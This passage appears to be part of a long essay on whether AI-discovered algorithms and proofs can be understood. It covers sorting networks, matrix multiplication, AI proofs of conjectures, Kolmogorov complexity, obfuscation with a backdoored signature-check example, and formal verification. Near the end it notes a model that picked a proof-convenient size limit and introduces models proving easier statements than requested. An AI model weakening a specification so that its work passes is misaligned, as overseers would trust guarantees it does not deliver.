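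A better case for the view came in 1995, when Hugues Juillé used simulated evolution to search for sorters. For 13 items, it found one with 45 compare-and-swap steps, when the best earlier design needed 46. Donald Knuth printed it in *The Art of Computer Programming* and could see no pattern in it. The zero-one principle reduces the check to 8,192 lists, so anyone can confirm that the sorter works without knowing why. It is a tiny, correct program with no known explanation beyond the check itself. But it saved only one step in 46, or about 2%, which few users would miss.

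Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, searched for faster routines to sort very short lists. It built programs one machine instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct, fast ones. Its routine for three items had 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version it was compared with, and its routine for five had 42 instead of 46. The three-item routine seemed at first to leave out a necessary step, but Mankowitz and colleagues explained in the same paper why it worked. The human routine found the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B was enough.

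That explanation takes one sentence, and the routines are also easy to check exhaustively. They only compare and move values, so the result depends only on the order of the values, and five values have only 541 possible orders, including ties. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, which Neri published later in 2023, gives a better routine for three items than AlphaDev's.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, provides a stronger example. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The school method uses 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. AlphaEvolve's method is a list of 48 products. Each is a weighted sum of entries from one matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the other, and weighted sums of these products give the answer. The products contain many unwanted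 terms, and nothing in the list explains why they all cancel.

A computer can check the list almost instantly, though. There are 256 ways to multiply an entry of one matrix by an entry of the other, and each of the 16 entries in the answer could contain any of these pairings. Expanding the products therefore gives 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0.

Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic made the method simpler to use by converting it to a version that still needs 48 multiplications but whose weights are ordinary fractions instead of complex numbers. But their version is also a list of products, with no short explanation of why 48 are enough. Of the programs discussed here that were found by search, AlphaEvolve's method and Juillé's sorter best support the view.

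It may be opaque partly because it is only a small improvement on a method that other people would eventually replace. Applied repeatedly to large matrices of size *n*, it takes about *n*^2.79 multiplications. In October, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described OpenAI results that include a completely different method, which takes about *n*^2.25 steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that OpenAI proved in November that no method can have a smaller exponent. This limit on speed does not restrict how clearly anyone could explain a correct method.

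### Algorithms and proofs that people made simpler

Some AI results of late 2026 were not hard to simplify, contrary to what we would expect if strong models tended to produce ideas that people can't grasp. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In a network where each link has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Computer scientists had been looking for decades for an algorithm that finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network.

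In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes a passage in which Khanna and his co-authors credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the algorithm carefully and then "to simplify and clarify the treatment". This is a direct counterexample to the claim that an algorithm beyond earlier human efforts must also be beyond human understanding. They don't say how much complexity they removed, so we can't tell how much of the original was needless.

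It also shows how little speed a programmer may lose by choosing a clear program. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower only by a factor of less than 5 for any network a computer could store. A programmer who can accept a somewhat slower program can use Joseph Kruskal's method from 1956, which takes about a dozen lines. It sorts the links by cost and keeps each one that doesn't complete a loop.

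#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

More is public about how people simplified the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a program has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and can look up one bit at a time. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can answer the question for most strings without vastly more look-ups than a quantum computer. Turturean (2026) proved it on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. According to Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model.

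The program that follows from the theorem is simple. It repeatedly looks up the most influential bit, meaning the one whose value most often affects the answer, until the remaining bits hardly matter. The hard part is proving that an influential bit always exists. Someone could read every line of the program and still not know whether it needs a hundred look-ups or a billion.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganised the argument into four main steps. A central idea is the *fractional certificate*. For a given string, it assigns a weight of zero or more to each bit, so that any string with a different answer differs in bits whose weights total at least 1. The certificate's cost is the sum of all its weights. Earlier work had shown that the mathematical functions describing quantum algorithms with few look-ups have cheap certificates.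 The new part shows that cheap certificates force some bit to be influential. If a fraction *μ* of the strings have the answer "yes" and every certificate costs at most *K*, their inequality gives

greatest influence of any bit ≥ 4*μ*(1 − *μ*) ÷ *K*²

For example, suppose the answer is the first bit. A certificate can put a weight of 1 on that bit and 0 on all the others, so *K* is 1. Half the strings have the answer "yes", so the formula gives an influence of at least 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. The influence is in fact exactly 1, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Proving the inequality in general takes much more work, but a reader can now see what the proof is for.

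Four days after Turturean posted a 60-page preprint, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, which builds on their own earlier framework. They had tried this route for four months with help from ChatGPT but lacked one ingredient, which Turturean's inequality about certificates supplied. They gave a self-contained proof of the special case they needed. They replaced much of Turturean's argument but kept the inequality, so it is a better candidate for the essential part of the proof than anything they removed.

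The simpler presentation by Blanc and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. For a function with variance *V* and degree *d* (a measure of its complexity), Turturean's proof guarantees a variable with influence of at least about *V*^2.5 ÷ *d*^6. Blanc and colleagues prove only *V*^8 ÷ *d*^12, because they chose clarity over the best exponents. With *V* at its maximum of ¼ and *d* equal to 10, and ignoring constant factors, their guarantee is about two billion times weaker. Mathematicians can accept this because the conjecture requires only some fixed exponents. If a program had to run quickly, a comparable loss of speed could make the clearer version useless.

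Work on the Komlós conjecture showed the same trade-off. The conjecture says that, given any list of vectors (rows of numbers), each of length at most 1, one can add some and subtract the others so that every number in the result stays within a fixed limit, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that lowered this limit from about 7.5 to 6.9. Many of the proof's complicated techniques turned out to be needed only to get the best limit, and several mathematicians published simpler versions.

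These cases support a narrower version of the view. People could understand the central idea, but sometimes had to accept a weaker result to make the argument simple. The hard-to-follow part yielded the stronger result, much as the constants in a fast leap-year check make the check fast. Nobody has shown that the stronger result requires a hard-to-follow argument, and a later proof may be both simple and strong.

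The claim that people understood the proofs also needs qualifying. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while preparing their explanation. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he announced it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that he believed it because other experts had gone through it and it had a certificate from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

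### Results that people haven't yet made clear

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, has been harder to understand. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate solutions than the standard ones is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she had to ask a model to assemble one basic claim from parts scattered through the text.

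Those faults are accidental, and a better writer could fix them. But Moshkovitz also called the central construction "some alien craziness". That strangeness could be closer to essential complexity, though she thinks there may be another proof with a more natural construction, which would make the strangeness accidental too.

Other readers have made some progress. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) extracts the new construction and states it in a few lines. The construction combines a function with random noise. The noise rarely changes the function's value, but large enough families of simple tests often detect it. A specialist can see from this statement what the construction has to do, but not how a person might have thought of it. The Lean version of the proof has 475 files, but not all of this material is new, because the files also prove several older theorems from scratch.

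The November 2026 AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a more extreme case. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will probably need years to distil and reconstruct its ideas. Nobody can yet tell whether the resulting argument will be short or still enormous.

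Some evidence suggests that AI proofs become less like human ones as problems get harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cited. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the AI was more likely to diverge from people where the proofs were more complex. An unfamiliar approach may take longer to review, but it isn't necessarily harder to follow once a reader knows it.

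A problem that is hard to solve can also have a solution that is easy to understand. In 2019, Hao Huang settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, which concerns how much a function's output can depend on single bits, after others had tried for decades. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, estimated that finding the proof had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than completely grasping it. So a program isn't necessarily opaque just because only a very strong model could find it.

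The successful simplifications also don't show that people can explain everything a model writes, because the known cases are a selected sample. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and a day later Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The results that had clear expositions within weeks mostly concern famous problems, which specialists were ready to study. If a result has no such audience, or if specialists try to simplify it and fail, there may be nothing to publish. The selection can also work in the other direction, since people are more likely to talk about a bizarre sorting program than about thousands of ordinary ones.

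Most of these examples also have an advantage over everyday software, because people can state exactly what a sorter must do or what a theorem claims. The specialists who simplified the proofs had days or months to spend on a single idea, often with an AI's help. A reviewer with an afternoon to check a change to a billing system may never understand it that well, even if someone could eventually explain every line clearly.

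## The view that the line between essential and accidental complexity cannot be drawn

The programmer Dan Luu doubts that there is a fact about whether code is needlessly or unavoidably complex, though people who argue over AI-written code assume there is one. In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020, updated 2022), he argues that Brooks called difficulties essential only because he couldn't imagine removing them.

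Brooks had claimed that most of the remaining work in programming was essential, so new tools could save little of it. Luu responds with examples of what new tools went on to do. Brooks thought languages had little more to offer, shortly before languages with automatic memory management came to be used for most programming. In 1995 he suggested that rebuilding a large program every day might be too much work, but a startup founded that year, where Luu later worked, rebuilt its software continuously.

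Luu gives a stronger example from his own job. He was analysing about 100 petabytes of data on how his company's software used its machines, and each query took around a year of processor time but finished within minutes. He estimates that one query would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers in 1986, and Cray seems to have made only 27 of them. Nobody then would have thought of attempting the job, so nobody could have sorted its difficulties into essential and accidental ones.

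Most of this shows that Brooks got the proportions wrong. When Luu says that less than 1% of the complexity in that job could have been essential, he is still using the distinction. He argues against the line itself in a footnote. Brooks accepted that buying a ready-made component reduces essential work, but denied that a better language could. Luu points out that a component for finding patterns in text may come as a separate library or as part of the language. It saves the programmer the same work either way, so that work can't be essential in one case and accidental in the other.

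### Requirements are choices

Tools change how people solve a problem, and Mark Seemann (2020) argues in *How does software development relate to reality?* that the problem isn't fixed either. He writes Brooks's claim as *c* = *E* + *a*, where total complexity *c* can fall only if the accidental part *a* does, because the essential part *E* is constant. Seemann thinks no constant *E* exists. In his example, a company with standard prices gives the German government a special discount on a huge order, and later someone else makes a different deal with the French. A program that handles both deals has to reproduce two improvised decisions that could easily have been different.

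Seemann also retells Dan North's story about users who insisted they had to be able to print their data. They needed the printouts only to type the data into another system, and they were amazed to hear that a program could transfer it for them.

Jon Suda, whose essay had prompted Seemann's, replied that even a team inventing something new has to know what it wants to achieve before it can build it. Some domains also stay hard whatever tools are used. *Accidental or Essential?*, an essay by a software engineer, gives the example of a banking system that must meet 30 regulatory requirements, complexity that "has to live somewhere in your software". Better tools may shorten the code for each rule, but the rules still apply unless a legislature changes them, so a code reviewer has to accept them as they are.

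Taking the requirements as fixed makes a definition possible. Teodorescu (2023), in *Reasoning about Complexity*, defines the complexity of a problem as that of its simplest solution, C(*P*) = min C(*Sᵢ*), and calls any complexity beyond that accidental. To estimate the minimum, he imagines a program that tries every possible output until one passes a set of tests. For sorting a list, he scores the search at 1 and each of two tests (nothing is missing, and the order is right) at 5, for a total of 11. An ordinary sorting routine scores 22, the number of facts he had to establish to see that it works.

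These numbers are inconsistent, because later in the article he gives the problem's score as 5, which makes the routine 4.4 times as complex as the problem instead of twice. His test for whether a list is in order, which he offers as a sketch, is also wrong, because it requires every item to have a later item at least as large, and the last item has no later item. The "simplest" program could take 77 years to sort 20 numbers, even if it tried a billion orders a second.

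Teodorescu gives the search a score of only 1 because programmers understand it well enough not to examine its parts each time. What counts as a single step therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

### What the reader already knows

A programmer who sees `sort(prices)` can tell from the name that the same prices will come back in ascending order, so they don't have to read the sorting code. That code could be the bitonic sorter, which few people could work out by reading it. Somebody still has to check the code, but only once for all later readers. The name helps only if it is accurate and the reader knows the word, so `median(prices)` is no help to someone who has never heard of a median.

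Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, accounted for this when testing how well people read scrambled code. They gave nearly all their functions the same neutral name, because a name like "bubblesort" would have let people skip the code. Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to work out by hand what 12 short functions would return for a given input. Each function came in one of five versions that did the same thing. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same functions to seven small language models. The table shows how often the students and the best model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, were right.

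| Version of the code | Students | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% |
| Meaningless variable names | 38.7% | 64.2% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% |
| Rearranged control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 31.1% | 56.2% |

Misleading names hurt the model's performance most, while the students handled them fairly well and had more trouble with rearranged control flow. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original code (40.5%), perhaps because the odd names made them trace the code carefully, though these figures come from few answers. Meaningless names cut the students' accuracy from 43.3% to 21.3% in JavaScript but raised it from 37.5% to 52.5% in Python.

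The tasks that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for the four models trained to reason, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three models, the correlation was close to zero. All seven models are tiny by late-2026 standards, so we can't infer from the results what code is hard for today's strongest models to read. But the results do make it doubtful that code can be clear or unclear regardless of who reads it.

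### The shortest program

One measure of a text's complexity that does not depend on the reader is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a text *s*, this is written *K*(*s*) and is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints *s* and stops. A text of a million zeros has a small *K* because one line of code prints it. Most texts have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs for each text to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand texts of *n* bits has a program shorter than *n* − 10 bits.

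The choice of language changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter, because a program in one language will run in another if you put an interpreter in front of it. That hardly matters for a text of a trillion characters. But an interpreter is far longer than a 24-line function, so for a function of that size, *K* may depend on whether the language comes with `sort`. Luu's point about libraries therefore applies to the formal measure too.

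No program can compute *K* for every text. Suppose someone wrote one, called `shortest`, in 10,000 characters. They could then write this:

```
for each text s, in order of length:
    if shortest(s) > 1000000:
        print s and stop
```

This program would print a text that no program of a million characters or fewer can print. But even with `shortest` included, the program would be only a little over 10,000 characters long. This is a contradiction, so `shortest` can't exist.

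In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin turned this argument into a limit on what people can prove. Roughly, almost all long texts need long programs, but past a certain length nobody can prove this about any particular text. More precisely, for any consistent axioms that cover basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number *L* such that no proof from those axioms shows *K*(*s*) > *L* for any text *s*. The reason is that we can replace `shortest` in the program above with a search through all possible proofs for one that shows *K*(*s*) > *L*. If the search succeeded, the program would print *s*. But the program needs only a proof checker, a few more lines and the digits of *L*, so for a large enough *L* it is shorter than *L* characters, which contradicts the proof. Programmers have written proof checkers for ordinary mathematics in a few hundred lines, so *L* is probably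 not very large.

Chaitin also proved a version about programs. He called a program elegant if no shorter one gives the same output. For his dialect of Lisp, he showed that a set of axioms can't be used to prove a program elegant if that program is more than a few hundred characters longer than the one that generates the axioms' theorems.

It is therefore impossible in general to prove that complexity is essential, but a shorter program with the same output proves that the extra length is accidental. For programs that take input, showing that the outputs match can be difficult, because there is no general method for deciding whether two programs give the same output for every input. In particular cases, people can often prove that they do or, as with the leap-year function, test every input that matters.

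Chaitin's limit applies to languages that can express any computation, and people can prove more about narrower ones. Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth proved that no fixed sequence of fewer than 19 compare-and-swap steps sorts eight numbers. Batcher's bitonic sorter uses 24 steps, and another of his methods uses 19. If compare-and-swap is the only operation allowed, 19 steps are essential and the bitonic sorter has five too many.

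For ordinary functions, the number of possible programs is a more immediate obstacle to finding the shortest one than Chaitin's theorem. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ texts of 100 characters, too many to search for a shorter program. But reviewers rarely need the shortest version. The programmer who wrote the header function in 15 fewer lines didn't have to know whether it could be shorter still.

The shortest program is often not the clearest. Many websites send browsers "minified" JavaScript, in which a tool has shortened variable names to a letter or two and removed the comments and line breaks. The result does the same job in fewer characters but is very hard to read.

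### Languages in which every program stops

A reviewer might want a guarantee that a program won't run forever. One way to get it is to use a language in which every loop has to fix its number of repetitions before it starts. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that, roughly, for some jobs the shortest program in such a language is enormously longer than an ordinary program that does the same thing.

For any language in which every program stops, and any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, there is a job that an unrestricted program of some length *n* can do but that no program in the restricted language can do in *g*(*n*) characters or fewer. If *g*(*n*) is 2ⁿ, for example, a restricted program might need more than 10³⁰⁰ characters to do what an unrestricted one does in 1,000.

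The proof resembles the one about `shortest`. In the restricted language, people can confirm that a program is the shortest for its job by running it alongside every shorter program until each of those has given a different answer on some input. Every run finishes, because every program in the language stops. An unrestricted program of length *n* can then search for a restricted program that is the shortest for its job and longer than *g*(*n*). When it finds one, it runs that program on the user's input. The unrestricted program therefore does the same job as the longer restricted one, but in *n* characters.

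Ordinary software avoids this huge increase in length because it has to finish in a reasonable time. A programmer can limit a loop to 10¹⁸ repetitions in one line, and a computer doing a billion repetitions a second would need over 30 years to reach that limit. The increase occurs only when a program runs for so long that the restricted language has no short way to write the limit. Gerard Holzmann's 2006 rules for safety-critical code, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, require a fixed upper limit on nearly every loop, and programmers manage to follow them.

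### Clear programs that nobody can recover

Even if a clear version of a program exists, finding it may be infeasible. This function decides whether to accept a signed message:

```c
bool accept(Message m, Key k) {
    if (equal(expand(k), TARGET)) return true;
    return signature_ok(m);
}
```

Here `expand` is a cryptographic generator that stretches a 16-byte key into 32 random-looking bytes, and `TARGET` is a 32-byte constant. If the programmer picked `TARGET` at random, almost certainly no key produces it. The first line then never has any effect, and the clear version of the function is just the second line. But if the programmer chose a secret key and computed `TARGET` from it, the first line is a backdoor that lets anyone with that key get any message approved. If the generator is secure, no feasible test can distinguish the two cases, so a reviewer can't find out whether the first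 line is dead code, like the unreachable branch in the header function, or an attack.

A reviewer would at least notice the strange line. Program obfuscation aims to hide that too. It scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals as little as possible to readers. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program, and they proposed a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Roughly, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Formally, an efficient obfuscator O must turn any program *C* into a program O(*C*) that gives the same answer as *C* on every input. In addition, for any *C*₀ and *C*₁ of the same size that agree on every input, any efficient test must accept O(*C*₀) and O(*C*₁) with probabilities that differ only negligibly.

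Suppose someone obfuscates three versions of `accept`, padded to the same size: one without the strange line, one with a random `TARGET`, and one with a backdoor. The clean version and the random one agree on every input, so they look alike after obfuscation. The random one and the backdoored one also look alike, because anyone who could tell them apart could tell the generator's output from random bytes. The clean version therefore looks like the backdoored one. A tool that reliably turned obfuscated programs back into clear ones would reveal the difference, so no efficient tool can do this.

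#### Do the assumptions still hold?

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscators exist if four problems are hard enough:

- **SXDH:** in two linked groups built from elliptic curves, telling *g*^(*ab*) from a random element when given *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*.
- **LWE:** solving linear equations when every equation contains a small error.
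- **LPN:** solving linear equations when a small share of them contain large random errors.
- **A simple generator:** telling its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

LWE has not been broken so far. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, discusses a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Lattices are the regular grids of points on which LWE-type problems are based. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that extra structure, and Jain and colleagues use the unstructured kind of LWE.

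SXDH is more doubtful. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't say which. If elliptic curves are weak at every size, SXDH is false and the proof fails. But the theorem concerns what happens as the groups grow, so it could still hold if an attack only makes 256 bits too few. Valsorda thinks a 384-bit curve might still be fine for now, which is a weak sign that larger sizes help.

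Neither the companies nor CIRG mentions LPN or the simple generator. CIRG does say that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. Inverting the generator is a puzzle of this kind, so the refutation should allow somewhat faster attacks on it. But Jain and colleagues assume much less than exponential difficulty, and CIRG describes the resulting attacks on structured lattices as only "slightly subexponential".

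A large quantum computer would break SXDH in any case. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several proposed obfuscators meant to resist quantum computers, including one that relies on a lattice problem called NTRU. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new quantum attack could affect the security analysis of a signature standard based on NTRU. The attack is faster only at sizes far beyond those in use, which protects today's users but is less reassuring for obfuscation, because its theorems are about large sizes.

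The case for these obfuscators is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, although none of these results rules them out. The unobfuscated `accept` function doesn't depend on the obfuscators. It needs only a secure generator, which programmers can build without elliptic curves or lattices.

#### Hidden versions in ordinary software

These results don't imply that a clear version of ordinary code usually can't be recovered. An obfuscator scrambles a program on purpose, and a reviewer can reject the result without understanding it. Rejecting code is harder when strange constants have a legitimate use. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG that used two constants of unexplained origin. A year later, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's output.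 Reviewers could not tell from the code whether anyone had. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Designers can avoid such suspicion by showing where their constants come from. For example, the constants in SHA-256, a widely used function for fingerprinting data, come from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers.

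## The view that code should be proved correct instead of read

A reviewer who can't tell whether the `accept` function contains a backdoor could instead ask for a proof that it accepts only messages with valid signatures. If the strange line is a backdoor, the claim is false and has no proof. If the programmer picked `TARGET` at random, the claim is almost certainly true, but no feasible search would find a proof, because a search that found one could also distinguish random constants from planted ones. Either way, the programmer has to delete the line to get a proof, and the reviewer doesn't have to work out what it was for.

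Formal verification applies this idea to whole programs, using a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input. The specification states what the program must do, not how. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, makes the strongest case for this approach. A proof covers every input, which tests can rarely do. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that a proof's contents hardly matter as long as the statement it proves is right. On this view, people read only the specification, however opaque the code is.

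De Moura adds that a slow program can serve as the specification if it is obviously correct. The plain leap-year function could be the specification for the fast one. A proof that the two agree would replace the loop that compares them year by year, and this approach would work even for functions with too many inputs to test. The proof could not be completed without the condition that the year is below 102,500, so the specification would have to include the limit hidden in the constants.

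### A proof of one small function

The function below finds where a number belongs in a sorted list. The task comes from *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models write proved code, but this version uses binary search, which is faster. The *precondition*, marked "requires", is what the caller must guarantee. The *postcondition*, marked "ensures", is what will then be true when the function returns. The *loop invariant* is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop.

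```c
// requires: n >= 0, and a[0] to a[n-1] are in ascending order
// ensures:  0 <= result <= n, items before the result are
//           less than target, and the remaining items are not
int find_place(const int a[], int n, int target) {
    int low = 0, high = n;
    while (low < high) {
        // invariant: 0 <= low <= high <= n, items before low are
        //            less than target, items from high on are not
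        int mid = low + (high - low) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < target) low = mid + 1;
        else high = mid;
    }
    return low;
}
```

The proof has four steps.

1. At the start, `low` is 0 and `high` is *n*. The list has no items before position 0 or from position *n* on, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds at the top of the loop, it still holds after one pass. Suppose the item at `mid` is less than the target. Because the list is in order, so is every item before it, and `low` can safely move to `mid + 1`. Otherwise, no item from `mid` on is less than the target, and `high` can move to `mid`.
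3. When the loop ends, `low` equals `high`. Everything before that position is less than the target and nothing after it is, which is the postcondition.
4. Each pass brings `low` and `high` at least one position closer together, so the loop does end.

Somebody has to find the invariant, but the reader can ignore it, because the proof fails if the invariant is wrong. A proof can also cover details that people miss. A more obvious way to find the middle is `(low + high) / 2`, but in a very long list that sum is too big for the computer's integers. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. A checker that models fixed-size integers would reject that line, but a proof in Dafny, one of the languages Zhao and colleagues used, would not reveal the bug, because Dafny's integers have unlimited size.

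The specification here is three lines long and the code is nine, so the reader saves little. The saving grows when the code gets more complicated and the specification doesn't.

### What proofs cost when people wrote them

AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum*, a library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, is an extreme case. Programmers write the routines in machine instructions and tune them for speed, partly with a superoptimizer. One routine for ARM processors uses 162 instructions to multiply two 256-bit numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Its specification has about 15 lines. The most important line gives the answer as `(m * n) MOD p_25519`, and the others specify where the numbers are in memory and which parts of the machine the routine may change. The proof covers the exact bytes the processor runs, so it doesn't depend on a compiler.

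Reading the code would be a poor substitute for proof. *Formally verified AES-XTS* says that an encryption routine in the same library, which handles five blocks of data at once, was too complex for manual review to guarantee that it was correct. Even with a proof, people still have to trust the model of the processor, the specification and the proof checker, according to AWS (2024). The formula for multiplication also leaves out how long the routine takes, and an attacker who can time a routine may be able to work out a secret key. The programmers wrote the code to avoid this, but only later added proofs that it does.

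Proofs used to take a great deal of work. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the verification of an operating system's kernel, the part that controls everything else on the machine. The proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and none of its 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods, and ran to 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages.

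Proving that the C code matched a detailed design uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up through testing, early use or automatic analysis. Evidence from CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, also suggests that proofs prevent bugs in practice. seL4's website quotes researchers who used about six years of processor time looking for cases in which CompCert produced wrong code. They found none in its latest version, though they had found bugs in every other compiler they tested.

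The seL4 project fits less well with the claim that people need to read only a short specification. Its most abstract specification has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Parts of it are very short, such as the rule for choosing which task to run next, which allows the system to pick any ready task or to idle. The C code maintains queues of tasks in order of priority, but a reader can't tell from the rule which task goes first.

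The need for a proof also limited how opaque the C code could be. The team banned several features of C that would have complicated the proof, and Klein and colleagues say that verification repeatedly pushed them toward simpler designs. One change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to prove again, because it broke assumptions that other parts of the proof relied on.

### Proofs written by AI

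AI has made proofs much cheaper. ImperialViolet describes its author's Lean decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. Several models could prove four properties of the function that builds its decoding table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. A fast decoder relies on these properties, and programmers would normally record them in a comment at best. But the models had to change the function first because its step-by-step style was hard to reason about. The decoder, which its author calls a toy, was also ten times slower than the standard one.

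De Moura describes a larger example, lean-zip, in which Claude wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. It chose that size limit because it was enough to finish the proof, not because of anything about compression.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer had another Claude agent attack lean-zip without telling it that the code had proofs. More than 105 million test runs revealed no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did reveal that a small malicious file could crash the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a theorem. The agent also found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that every proof about a Lean program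 assumes is correct.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem, and had found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries. That is about 750,000 lines for each place, far more than anyone will read, but the property they prove can be stated in one sentence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for inputs under 64 MB and in a simplified model of the machine, the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs do not show that the libraries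 return correct answers.

The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean.

Anyone who relies on so much unread material has to trust the checker. AI agents found errors in Lean's checker in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean responded by shipping four more checkers, so that people can run the same proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. This checker executes 31% fewer instructions than the official one on Lean's main library of mathematics, so proved code isn't necessarily slow.

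Proofs about heavily optimised code were harder for models, at least early in the year. In *s2n-bignum-bench*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex 2,284 statements that human experts had proved for s2n-bignum, and the model proved 5.3% of them. It had one attempt at each and no access to the proof checker, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

### When the model proves something easier

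Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to write and prove 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proof. Verus works similarly but checks Rust programs, so the model also has to handle details of memory and number sizes. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the reasoning itself. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages. The models saw the checker's error messages and could revise their answers, up to 8 times for GPT-5.3 Codex and up to 15 times in most other cases. An AI judge then decided whether each program that passed used the requested algorithm. The table shows the share of tasks that passed the checker, then the share that the judge also accepted.

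| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
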